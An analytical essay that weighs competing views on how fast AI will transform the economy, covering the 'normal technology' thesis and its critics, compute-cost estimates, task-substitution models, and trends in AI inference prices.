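For an earlier paper, Kapoor and Narayanan had compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, for example whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. None used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

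They think safety is a major reason for this lag, since developers struggle to anticipate how a complex model will behave outside their tests. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" diagnoses that doctors had already made.

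The sepsis tool supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument better than the list does. An insurer may keep an old statistical method simply because a newer one would hardly improve its predictions. Their own work on "AI snake oil" gives reason to suspect this, since they stress there how hard it is to predict what people will do. They accept that the lag and its causes need more study.

Regulation adds to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such limits to last, and also want them to. In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman concludes that their case rests mostly on a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on a choice to keep people in charge. A forecaster who thinks this choice is wise still has to ask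 whether governments and companies will make it.

### What exam scores leave out

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that benchmarks favour the tasks that matter least to professional work, because those tasks are easier to score. The bar exam, for example, tests legal knowledge more than practical skill. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is much harder to score, since good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer studies in which professionals try an AI product in realistic conditions. They say such studies generally found modest benefits, mostly from helping people rather than replacing them.

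Forecasting questions can have the same flaw. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus used exams in mathematics, physics and computer science to measure "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but AI could pass those exams without being able to take over any particular job.

This is also how Kapoor and Narayanan answer the charge of moving the goalposts. They compare AI researchers to mountaineers who reach what looked like the summit and find a higher one behind it. They expect the goalposts to keep moving for economic reasons too, because people shift to work that machines cannot yet do, and that work becomes the new test. The comparison explains why a test can turn out to be too easy, but it could also excuse replacing the test any number of times. It is more convincing from people who say in advance what would prove them wrong, as Narayanan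 did in his conversation with Cotra.

### The speed limit

The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and the better data from those drives improved the software. That cycle took over two decades, because each round put people at risk and companies could expand only gradually.

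Narayanan thinks AI agents face a milder version of this speed limit in most jobs. He told Cotra that agents can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers will not always have to write rules for them. But much of the learning will have to happen inside real organisations, where mistakes cost money and employees have never written down much of what they know. Privacy may also prevent firms from sharing what their agents learn.

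Suppose a company lets an agent handle 100 refund requests on its own, checks for harm, and then allows ten times as many. Reaching 100 million requests takes six such increases. The process takes three years if the company watches the results for six months before each increase, and twelve years if it watches for two years each time. A faster model would not shorten either period much.

The example also shows that a speed limit does not by itself imply decades of delay. The delay depends on how long each round lasts and how boldly the company expands. Kapoor and Narayanan expect many industries, and sometimes individual organisations, to go through their own rounds. That would add a lot of cost but less delay, because industries can learn at the same time.

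### The precedent of electric factories

To argue that diffusion is slow, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electricity. In notes on *AI as Normal Technology*, Velikov dates electric motors to the 1880s and the gains in factory productivity to the 1920s. Dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

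Factory owners at first installed electric power without changing the rest of the factory. Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain. Machines still drew power from heavy overhead shafts and stood clustered around them. The gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own small motor. Without the shafts, architects could design lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order the work required.

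Firms had to discover these arrangements by experiment, changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers as they went. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that electricity offered owners little until someone had worked out how to use it, so those who waited were not merely resisting change. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, sees the same problem in AI. He thinks algorithms and computing power are plentiful, but few people have the willingness and imagination to rebuild old workflows.

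This history is better evidence for the importance of reorganisation than for how long it will take with AI. If AI took 40 years from the release of ChatGPT, the gains would arrive in about 2062. If the 40 years began with the rise of deep learning in 2012, they would arrive in 2052. If firms now learn twice as fast, the two dates become 2042 and 2032. Either 2052 or 2062 would fit a forecast of long timelines much better than 2032.

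Learning to use AI may take less time than learning to use earlier technologies did. An article published by the IMF (2025) warns against expecting immediate gains from new technology, but says that information technology raised productivity faster, and by more, than steam did at a comparable stage, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. Adopting AI also requires much less construction than electrifying a factory, and an AI model can help plan the reorganisation that adoption requires.

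AI may also speed up research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both a general-purpose technology and a "method of invention", a tool that, like the microscope, makes research more productive. But they warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

### Four misreadings

Interest in the "normal technology" essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, which its authors found strange. Some readers take the phrase to mean that AI progress is about to stall. Their guide in AI as Normal Technology says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They are right that neither event would reveal much about diffusion, but a long run of breakthroughs in messy, practical work should count against a theory that includes a speed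 limit on learning.

A "normal" technology can still be harmful or unpredictable. The guide points out that social media and cars had large effects that few people foresaw, and that chatbots are already having some of their own.

Another mistake is to confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature in one day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, how often and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that instant deployment has removed one source of delay, but think it speeds up diffusion only slightly.

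The remaining misreading is that the economic argument also covers AI's dangers. Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument, but he thought that AI's risks could justify extraordinary government restrictions. In a May 2026 reply, they explained that the argument does not apply to misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on how well society prepares. Cyberattacks could therefore rise suddenly even if AI affects jobs slowly.

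### The charge of "cope"

In the December 2025 essay that Grilo reposted, Patel argued that companies would find truly human-like AI easier to take on than new staff. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring is risky because employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, but a company that had vetted one AI could run as many copies as it liked. If models were that capable, Patel argued, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He therefore called it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for AI companies' much lower revenue, which he took as a sign that the models still lacked abilities.

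Kapoor and Narayanan could accept most of this, because Patel is describing an AI that does not exist yet. They would dispute how easily a firm could vet it. They have written that they are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be drop-in replacements that spare firms the work of careful evaluation and integration. A company would have to learn how an agent handles the rare cases in that company's work, and a fault in one copy would be present in every copy.

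They could also reply that revenue is a poor measure of ability. Once machines take over a task, its price tends to fall far below what people used to charge, so AI companies might never earn as much as the workers they replace. This describes a mature market better than the present one, in which firms still pay people to do most of the work. If a model could reliably do a $60,000 job for $6,000, employers would have a strong reason to buy it now. Patel is right that slow uptake would then need explaining, but low revenue does not show whether employers already have that option.

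### The immigrant argument

Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who observes that highly skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, without anyone having to redesign it for them. Byrnes argues that AI with the same abilities will be able to do whatever they do. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, he also complains that the economic terms "labor" and "capital" make it harder to think clearly about future AI. For example, someone who thinks of AI as capital might assume that people have to fit it into their work, as they do with a machine, even if it could learn how the work is done and fit in as a new employee does.

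A serious objection to the comparison with electrification is that a manager could fill a vacancy with an AI that can do the job, without reorganizing the workplace, whereas a factory owner may need a new building to benefit from electric motors.

Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that immigrants arrive in a society already set up for human workers. Immigrants can sign contracts, hold licences and answer for their mistakes in court, yet a foreign doctor may still wait years for permission to practise. In a related example, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. They think people will not and should not allow this.

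Their answer is strongest for regulated work and much weaker for other work. A foreign programmer may need only a few weeks to become useful, and an AI with the same skills should not need decades. But even if individual jobs are filled quickly, slow sectors can hold back the rest of the economy, as Ramani and Wang argued. A country could fill every programming vacancy at once and still have to wait for power stations and clinical trials. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) makes a similar point using the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, which was partly inspired by the failed seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

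### AI that does its own integration

In Second Thoughts, Newman expected people with short timelines to reply that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. For example, a capable agent might connect itself to a firm's old software and write its own manual. Newman also thought they might point to start-ups and lightly regulated countries that could adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws.

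Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a broader objection in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and they think the resulting models will do so much that Kapoor and Narayanan's calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many limits on AI come from outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. They add that earlier technology has already made much routine work efficient, which leaves bottlenecks that AI may not relieve. In some fields, competition also offsets the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but the case may take just as long.

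Some of these outside limits look more durable than others. Redesigning a workflow or writing a training course is intellectual work, and AI as capable as Alexander expects could do much of it. But it could not grant itself a medical licence or learn in a week whether a drug is safe after five years. Start-ups could avoid having to reorganise an old firm, but new firms also existed during electrification, and the gains still took decades to appear. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

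Cotra raised a different objection, that the most cautious adopters determine when AI takes over the last job but not when it first has explosive effects. AI companies might use their systems almost entirely for research and release few useful products until the systems were extremely capable, so everyone else would feel the change suddenly. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expects much of the learning to require deployment. But he agreed that his views would change substantially if AI companies' internal records showed AI systems acting as team leaders and controlling large sums of money.

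### What the two camps agreed

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. On 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with people who wrote *AI 2027*.

Their agreement depends on a definition of "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They agreed on the following:

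- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, which industries adopt gradually.
- If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be normal.
- AI may outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
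- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

In the second point, Kapoor and Narayanan make an important concession to Patel and Byrnes. They accept that their framework would fail if AI with all the abilities of a skilled immigrant arrived soon. They do not expect this, because they think AI can develop such abilities only through real-world experience. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

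Both camps made these near-term predictions, so their outcomes cannot show which camp is right. For instance, both expected high benchmark scores in 2026. The signatories also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical breakthrough that Todd reports for September 2026 may already contradict this, if the result is confirmed and the AI did the work on its own. Both camps would then have been wrong about capability, but this would barely affect the argument about adoption.

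### Adoption or missing abilities

Two explanations for AI's limited effects predict different results if developers never release another model and firms spend the next thirty years making the best use of existing ones. The effects should eventually become transformative if adoption alone is holding them back, but they should level off well before then if the models lack abilities that most jobs require.

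Each side accepts part of the other's explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan also think today's agents are too unreliable for much useful work, and the future they describe includes far more advanced AI. Patel accepted that existing models could eliminate some white-collar jobs. Combining the two explanations is reasonable, but a sceptic can misuse the combination to explain any outcome, by blaming the models when they fail and the firms when the models succeed.

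Several observations would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Observation | If adoption is the main limit | If missing abilities are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new firm organises all its work around existing models | It needs far fewer people than its rivals | It still needs people in most jobs |
| A much better model comes out | Little changes until firms reorganise | Useful work by AI increases within months |
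| Similar firms use the same model for several years | The best-organised firms pull far ahead | All of them run into the same failures |

Programming gives some support to the second explanation. The agents that Wiblin describes became useful soon after the models improved in late 2025, and firms did not have to reorganise first. But programmers can often try a tool without asking many people, and they can check its work. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect adoption to be fastest in work like this, so the same observation in medicine or accountancy would be much stronger evidence.

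Narayanan accepted a more direct test of the speed limit. Cotra asked what he would think if AI learned mainly from games, programming and simulations, and then did well at messy tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan said that significant generalisation like this, or a truly convincing simulation, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". He thought the best experiment would be to have AI develop, wholly or mostly in a laboratory, a practical skill such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

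In Cotra's illustration of success, an AI that had made ten million attempts at various video games might need only 10,000 examples of long, real-world tasks to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million. Firms would still have to collect those examples, but a thousandfold reduction would greatly weaken the speed limit.

Playing rock-paper-scissors with new models gave Narayanan a small reason for doubt. He let the model move first and won every time. When he asked one why he was so good, its answer suggested that he could read robot minds. The answer missed that players normally move at the same time, which is impossible in a chat. OpenAI's models had improved at this by early 2025 but still gave confused answers, and he suspected that better reasoning would not make up for a poor understanding of context.

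Software is a poor field for testing whether laboratory results carry over to real work, because laboratory programming exercises closely resemble the real work. In May 2026 Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither it nor the code. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the models may have seen many examples. The critics still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

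A clear success at Narayanan's test would weaken both explanations for delay, since it would show that developers can give models job skills without years of deployment. Firms would still need time to adopt the result, and laws might still restrict it. Failure would be harder to interpret. Patel would blame the models' inability to learn as people do, while Narayanan would blame a lack of experience in real organisations. To distinguish between these explanations, a company could let agents work in its accounts department for a couple of years and train them on everything that happened. Steady improvement would support Narayanan's explanation, while continued mistakes on each new kind of invoice would support Patel's.

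## The view that transformation requires cheap automation of most work

Unlike Patel and Narayanan, who disagree about what is holding AI back, Ege Erdil puts a lot of weight on the price of computing. In an April 2025 essay, he argued that AI will at first need at least as much computation to do all remote work as the brains of the people who do it now, and that the world will take many years to build that much computing power. This is one reason for his median estimate of 20 years, though he gave full automation a 30% chance within ten. He also relied on a revenue trend, and doubted that AI research done by AI would bring the date forward much by itself.

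### Moravec's paradox as a claim about cost

Erdil thinks AI soon becomes far faster and cheaper than people mainly at tasks that human brains do badly, not at every task it can do, as people often assume. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. The advantage shrinks as AI moves to work that people do well. He expects it to be small or absent for the last remote jobs to be automated, so an AI that could do those jobs might still cost too much to replace anyone.

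Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, explains why the brain should be so efficient at some tasks. Storing the strengths of its roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes at one byte each, far more than the 400 megabytes or so that the human genome holds. Evolution could therefore shape only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. Evolution refined these most for old skills that affected survival, such as seeing and moving.

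From this he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late. The first half of that prediction has held up well so far. But remote work involves no physical labor, so the paradox suggests it will be automated late only if evolution also refined our ability to plan, use common sense and adapt to changed circumstances. Erdil thinks it did, but this is less certain than it is for vision, because our ancestors did not do office work.

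Narayanan disputes the paradox itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that the paradox would be remarkable if true, because researchers could then predict AI's next abilities just from how hard tasks are for people.

### How much computing power remote work would need

Erdil turns the cost claim into a date by comparing the world's AI chips with the world's brains:

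1. If chips keep improving at their present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years' time.
2. Spending of $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 10²⁶ operations per second.
3. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴, or roughly 10²⁵.
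4. AI would therefore have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

He calls this a good default point at which to expect AI's work to become more economically important than people's. The world was far from that point when he wrote. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to only four million brains. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips that year, a hundredth of the budget he assumes.

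The inputs are very uncertain. For the brain alone, his 2024 essay gives a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, mostly because a connection may fire anywhere from once to 100 times a second. Since the estimate simply multiplies and divides its inputs, a tenfold error in any of them has the same effect on the date. How many years that amounts to depends on how fast computing power is growing at the time:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Where the rate comes from | Years by which a tenfold change moves the date |
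|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Better chips for a fixed budget | about 6 |
| 1.7 times | The average growth between Erdil's 2024 and 2045 figures | about 4.5 |
| 2.5 times | Recent growth in chip sales | about 2.5 |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, released roughly nine years earlier, in 2016. The last rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. At Erdil's average rate, the date would move from 2045 to about 2040 if the brain needed only 10¹⁴ operations per second, or to about 2050 if it needed 10¹⁶.

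His assumption about growth matters more than any of these inputs. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold each year from its 2024 level, it would match all human brains in about 2033. It would take until 2045 only if growth slowed a great deal. That is plausible, since no industry can increase its spending at such a rate for long, but the date then depends largely on a forecast about investment.

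The comparison with all human brains is also stricter than his argument requires. His premise is that AI needs as much computation as the people who now do remote work, and most people don't work remotely. If one person in twenty did, the requirement would fall by a factor of 20, which would bring the date forward by about six years at his average growth rate. His date is also for when AI has ten times the computing power of all human brains, though his stated threshold is parity.

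A newer estimate provides a rough check on the figure of 10¹⁵. In an October 2026 report in *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. If Erdil's 2024 total grew by a factor of 2.5 each year for three years and each agent needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could run about 62 million agents, which is within that range. Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of memory chips instead of counting operations, so the agreement is some evidence that today's best agents use about as much hardware as Erdil assumed a worker would need.

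It also raises a problem for Erdil. Agents can run all day and night, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Between 33 million and 171 million agents could therefore run for as many hours as about 150 million to 750 million employees work. Companies will use many of those chips for other things, but a hardware shortage can hardly explain a delay of two decades unless agents that can do every remote job need far more computation than today's agents. Erdil expects that they will, so his estimate depends on Moravec's paradox applying to office work.

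He also cites the AI industry's revenue in early 2025, which was only about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100, close to world output per person. An H100 has roughly the raw processing power of a human brain, so AI brought in not much more money per unit of computation than people do. The figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously.

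Revenue per chip probably understates how productively AI companies use their chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Some of the rest belonged to companies that use AI for purposes like advertising and don't record the income as AI revenue. Erdil accepts that AI workers will eventually have large advantages, because developers can train a model once and run many copies of it, and companies can assign scarce chips to the most valuable jobs first. He only doubts that these advantages will appear before AI has automated most of the economy.

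### Why automating half the work may change little

Even very cheap AI could have a small effect on total output if it did only some of the work. Suppose a company has 100 employees and makes a product that requires ten tasks in fixed proportions, with ten people on each. If AI does five of the tasks for free and the 50 people who did them move to the other five, each remaining task has twice as many people and output doubles. If AI does nine of the tasks, all 100 people can work on the last one and output rises tenfold, but further improvements in AI at the other nine would not raise it any more.

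These are upper limits, because they assume that everyone can do the remaining work. If the 50 people whose tasks AI took over cannot do anything else the company needs, output stays the same and the company saves half its wages.

Real production is more flexible than a model in which tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0. When σ is between 0 and 1, doing more of one task partly makes up for doing less of another, but every task remains essential. When σ is above 1, the economy can in principle manage without some tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses σ = 0.3 and calls essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones hold back the whole economy.

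In their model, if tasks that account for a share s of total costs become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If all the work starts out as labour and the displaced workers are equally good at the remaining tasks, it rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table applies both formulas to the example:

| Share of work AI does for nothing | σ = 0, workers stay idle | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
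|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no gain | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | no gain | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | no gain | 100 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The economic gain from automation depends as much on what displaced workers do next as on how many tasks AI takes over. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise US output by only about 2% or less, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Unlimited free cognitive work of every kind, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 18%. Both calculations hold everything else constant, so they leave out what displaced workers would produce elsewhere. If those workers doubled the labour available for the remaining jobs, the gain in the same model would be about 48%. Spread over twenty years, that would add only about two percentage points to annual growth.

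The value of σ matters even more. Matthew Barnett studied much the same question in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He found that 34% of job tasks could be done remotely, and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to other jobs and that the amount of remote work would increase 100- to 1,000-fold. The economy then doubles if σ is 0.5, which he considers very pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. He thinks the larger increase is more likely.

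Barnett's main evidence comes from the Covid pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall came from people who stopped working. He infers that remote tasks can replace many in-person ones. But an accountant who works from home does the same task in a different place, so the shift to remote work doesn't show that more accounting can make up for a lack of nurses. Barnett accepts that many jobs may have been suitable for remote work all along, but argues that this would still imply a large effect, because AI could then do more of the work.

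He also cites studies of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, which suggest a value of about 4 after correction for publication bias. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily machines replace labour, for which a review found an average of 0.3. The studies of machines seem more relevant, but neither kind measures what happens when machines can do the thinking.

The history of computers is more direct evidence for weak links. Computers' share of US business income rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a larger share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early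 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen by the same factor.

### Where Acemoglu's low estimate comes from

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years is low because it assumes AI will change little. In the calculation that Erdil reconstructed, AI takes over only 4.6% of tasks and makes them about 15% cheaper, so weak links hardly matter. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario, by contrast, AI does a third of the economy's work perfectly and at no cost, and the remaining work holds output back.

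The number of tasks AI does affects the gain more than the savings on each task. If AI did the same 4.6% of tasks for free, the formula with σ = 0.3 would still give a gain of only about 2%. Doing ten times as many tasks would raise the gain far more.

According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel used much the same method as Acemoglu but questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. That is ten times his estimate but still far short of an industrial revolution.

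### Slow dates and explosive outcomes

In the same models, growth becomes extreme once AI can do everything. In the example with fixed proportions, raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from ten times to a hundred times the original level. Automating the last few tasks raises this limit more than automating all the earlier ones, and automating the final task removes it.

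Growth can then lead to more growth. As long as some tasks need people, a country that doubles its machines gets less than twice the output, because the number of people hasn't changed. If machines do everything, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and their owners can invest part of the output in more machines. Better technology speeds up this growth further.

Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities. In the version based on the record of private business since 1950, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises only from 2.0% to about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which widens the gap to 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people,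 growth then accelerates so much that income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

Their paper is preliminary, and its measure of past automation is shaky. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, and describe this step as "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the evidence implies a gap in private business of at least 0.1 points, instead of at least 3.6.

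Erdil expects no great acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, and explosive growth after that. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu judged most objections to explosive growth unlikely to hold, reasoning that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. They considered slow automation one of the more compelling reasons for doubt. Automation would be slow only if AI needed far more computing power to do everything than to start speeding up growth, and Erdil's later estimates suggest that this may be the case.

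Automating all remote work would still leave plumbing, nursing and construction, and by Erdil's own account of Moravec's paradox, physical jobs will be automated last. If σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti think, the economy could reach Erdil's 20-year milestone before growth speeds up much. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, even Barnett was only 70–80% sure that growth would exceed 30% a year if AI matched people at everything and ran on as little computation as a brain. Erdil added that mathematics is one input to scientific progress, which has perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone would not rapidly increase the number of inventions.

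Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would put their effort into whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also has no "digital workers", whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grew slowly. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. These changes would probably speed up automation, but a task that remained hard to automate despite the extra effort would still limit output.

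Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because an attacker has to break only one link to damage the whole chain.

### What has happened to the price of AI

The price of using AI models has fallen quickly since ChatGPT appeared. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. But newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper answer.

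Several studies therefore measure the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and their results differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it fell by a factor of 13 each year, using tests of mathematics, science and games. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a factor of about 64 each year for programming tasks in which the model revises its work after feedback.

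Part of the disagreement may come from how recently AI had reached the performance levels whose costs each study tracked. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 75 and slightly under five, respectively. Studies of new and old performance levels could therefore find very different rates of decline even if all of them measured correctly.

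Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the Epoch AI study. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctorate-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The study counted the tokens each model used, so the fall in cost accounts for any increase in answer length. But it assumed that users always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few do, and developers may have trained some models specifically for the tests.

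Meanwhile, the cost of the best available performance has risen. *The Price of Progress* attributes much of the recent progress on benchmarks to more expensive models. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models score higher the longer they run, so record results keep getting more expensive even as last year's results become cheap. Epoch AI estimates that training costs for the leading models are also growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

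Toby Ord and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain disagree about which of these trends matters more. In gu-log's summary of the dispute, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Ord argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by making them think longer and take more steps. A company pays for training once but pays for the extra thinking every time it uses the model. Denain cites FrontierMath results showing that a model can match another's score with far less reasoning, and takes them as evidence that long thinking is a temporary expense.

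Both may be right, but about different times, because a new ability can be very expensive when it first appears and become cheap later. A forecast of when AI will replace workers therefore depends mainly on how long the expensive period lasts. Suppose the first AI able to do a certain job costs 100 times as much as an employee. If its cost falls by a factor of 13 each year, it will match the employee's cost in under two years. If the cost falls by a factor of five each year, that will take just under three years. If the only improvement comes from better chips, which cut the cost by a factor of 1.5 each year, it will take more than eleven years.

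Erdil's long timeline depends on something closer to the last case. His estimate assumes better chips and bigger budgets, and he doubts that better software lowers costs evenly across all kinds of tasks. The price studies are evidence against his view, because costs have fallen much faster than better chips alone could explain. Their weakness is the choice of tasks, since Moravec's paradox implies that computers should handle science questions and chess puzzles cheaply. The programming study uses tasks closer to a real job, but its task sets are small and limited to work a computer can check. None of these studies measures the cost of having an agent manage someone's accounts for a month.

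The total supply of computing power could also limit adoption, even as the cost of each answer falls. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, companies will have to bid against each other for chips, and users may not get all the savings. A year earlier, Erdil suggested that supply was already a tighter limit than demand.

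Narayanan also has long timelines, but he expects cost barriers to fade soon. A reliable but very expensive shopping agent would therefore impress him much more than it would impress Erdil, who expects AI to be expensive when it first does such work.

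## What revenue, adoption, output and employment show

Almost nobody in this debate expected AI to transform the economy by the end of 2026. The fact that it has not done so is therefore weak evidence for long timelines and weak evidence against short ones. The details are more useful, because the views predict different patterns in them. Few writers have spelled out such predictions, so several entries in this table are inferences from their arguments:

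| Measure | If models lack abilities that jobs require | If adoption sets the pace | If AI is expensive at the hardest work | If timelines are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of AI companies | Large in a few kinds of work, then levels off | Rises steadily, well behind ability | Roughly follows the supply of chips | Keeps multiplying and spreads to most occupations |
| Use by firms | Wide but shallow | Slow, above all in regulated work | Deep only where AI is cheap | Wide and soon deep |
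| Finished software | Much more code, few more products | Large gains, earlier than elsewhere | Large gains, since AI programs cheaply | Large gains |
| Jobs | Few whole jobs disappear | Change takes decades | Remote jobs go late | Clear losses within a few years |

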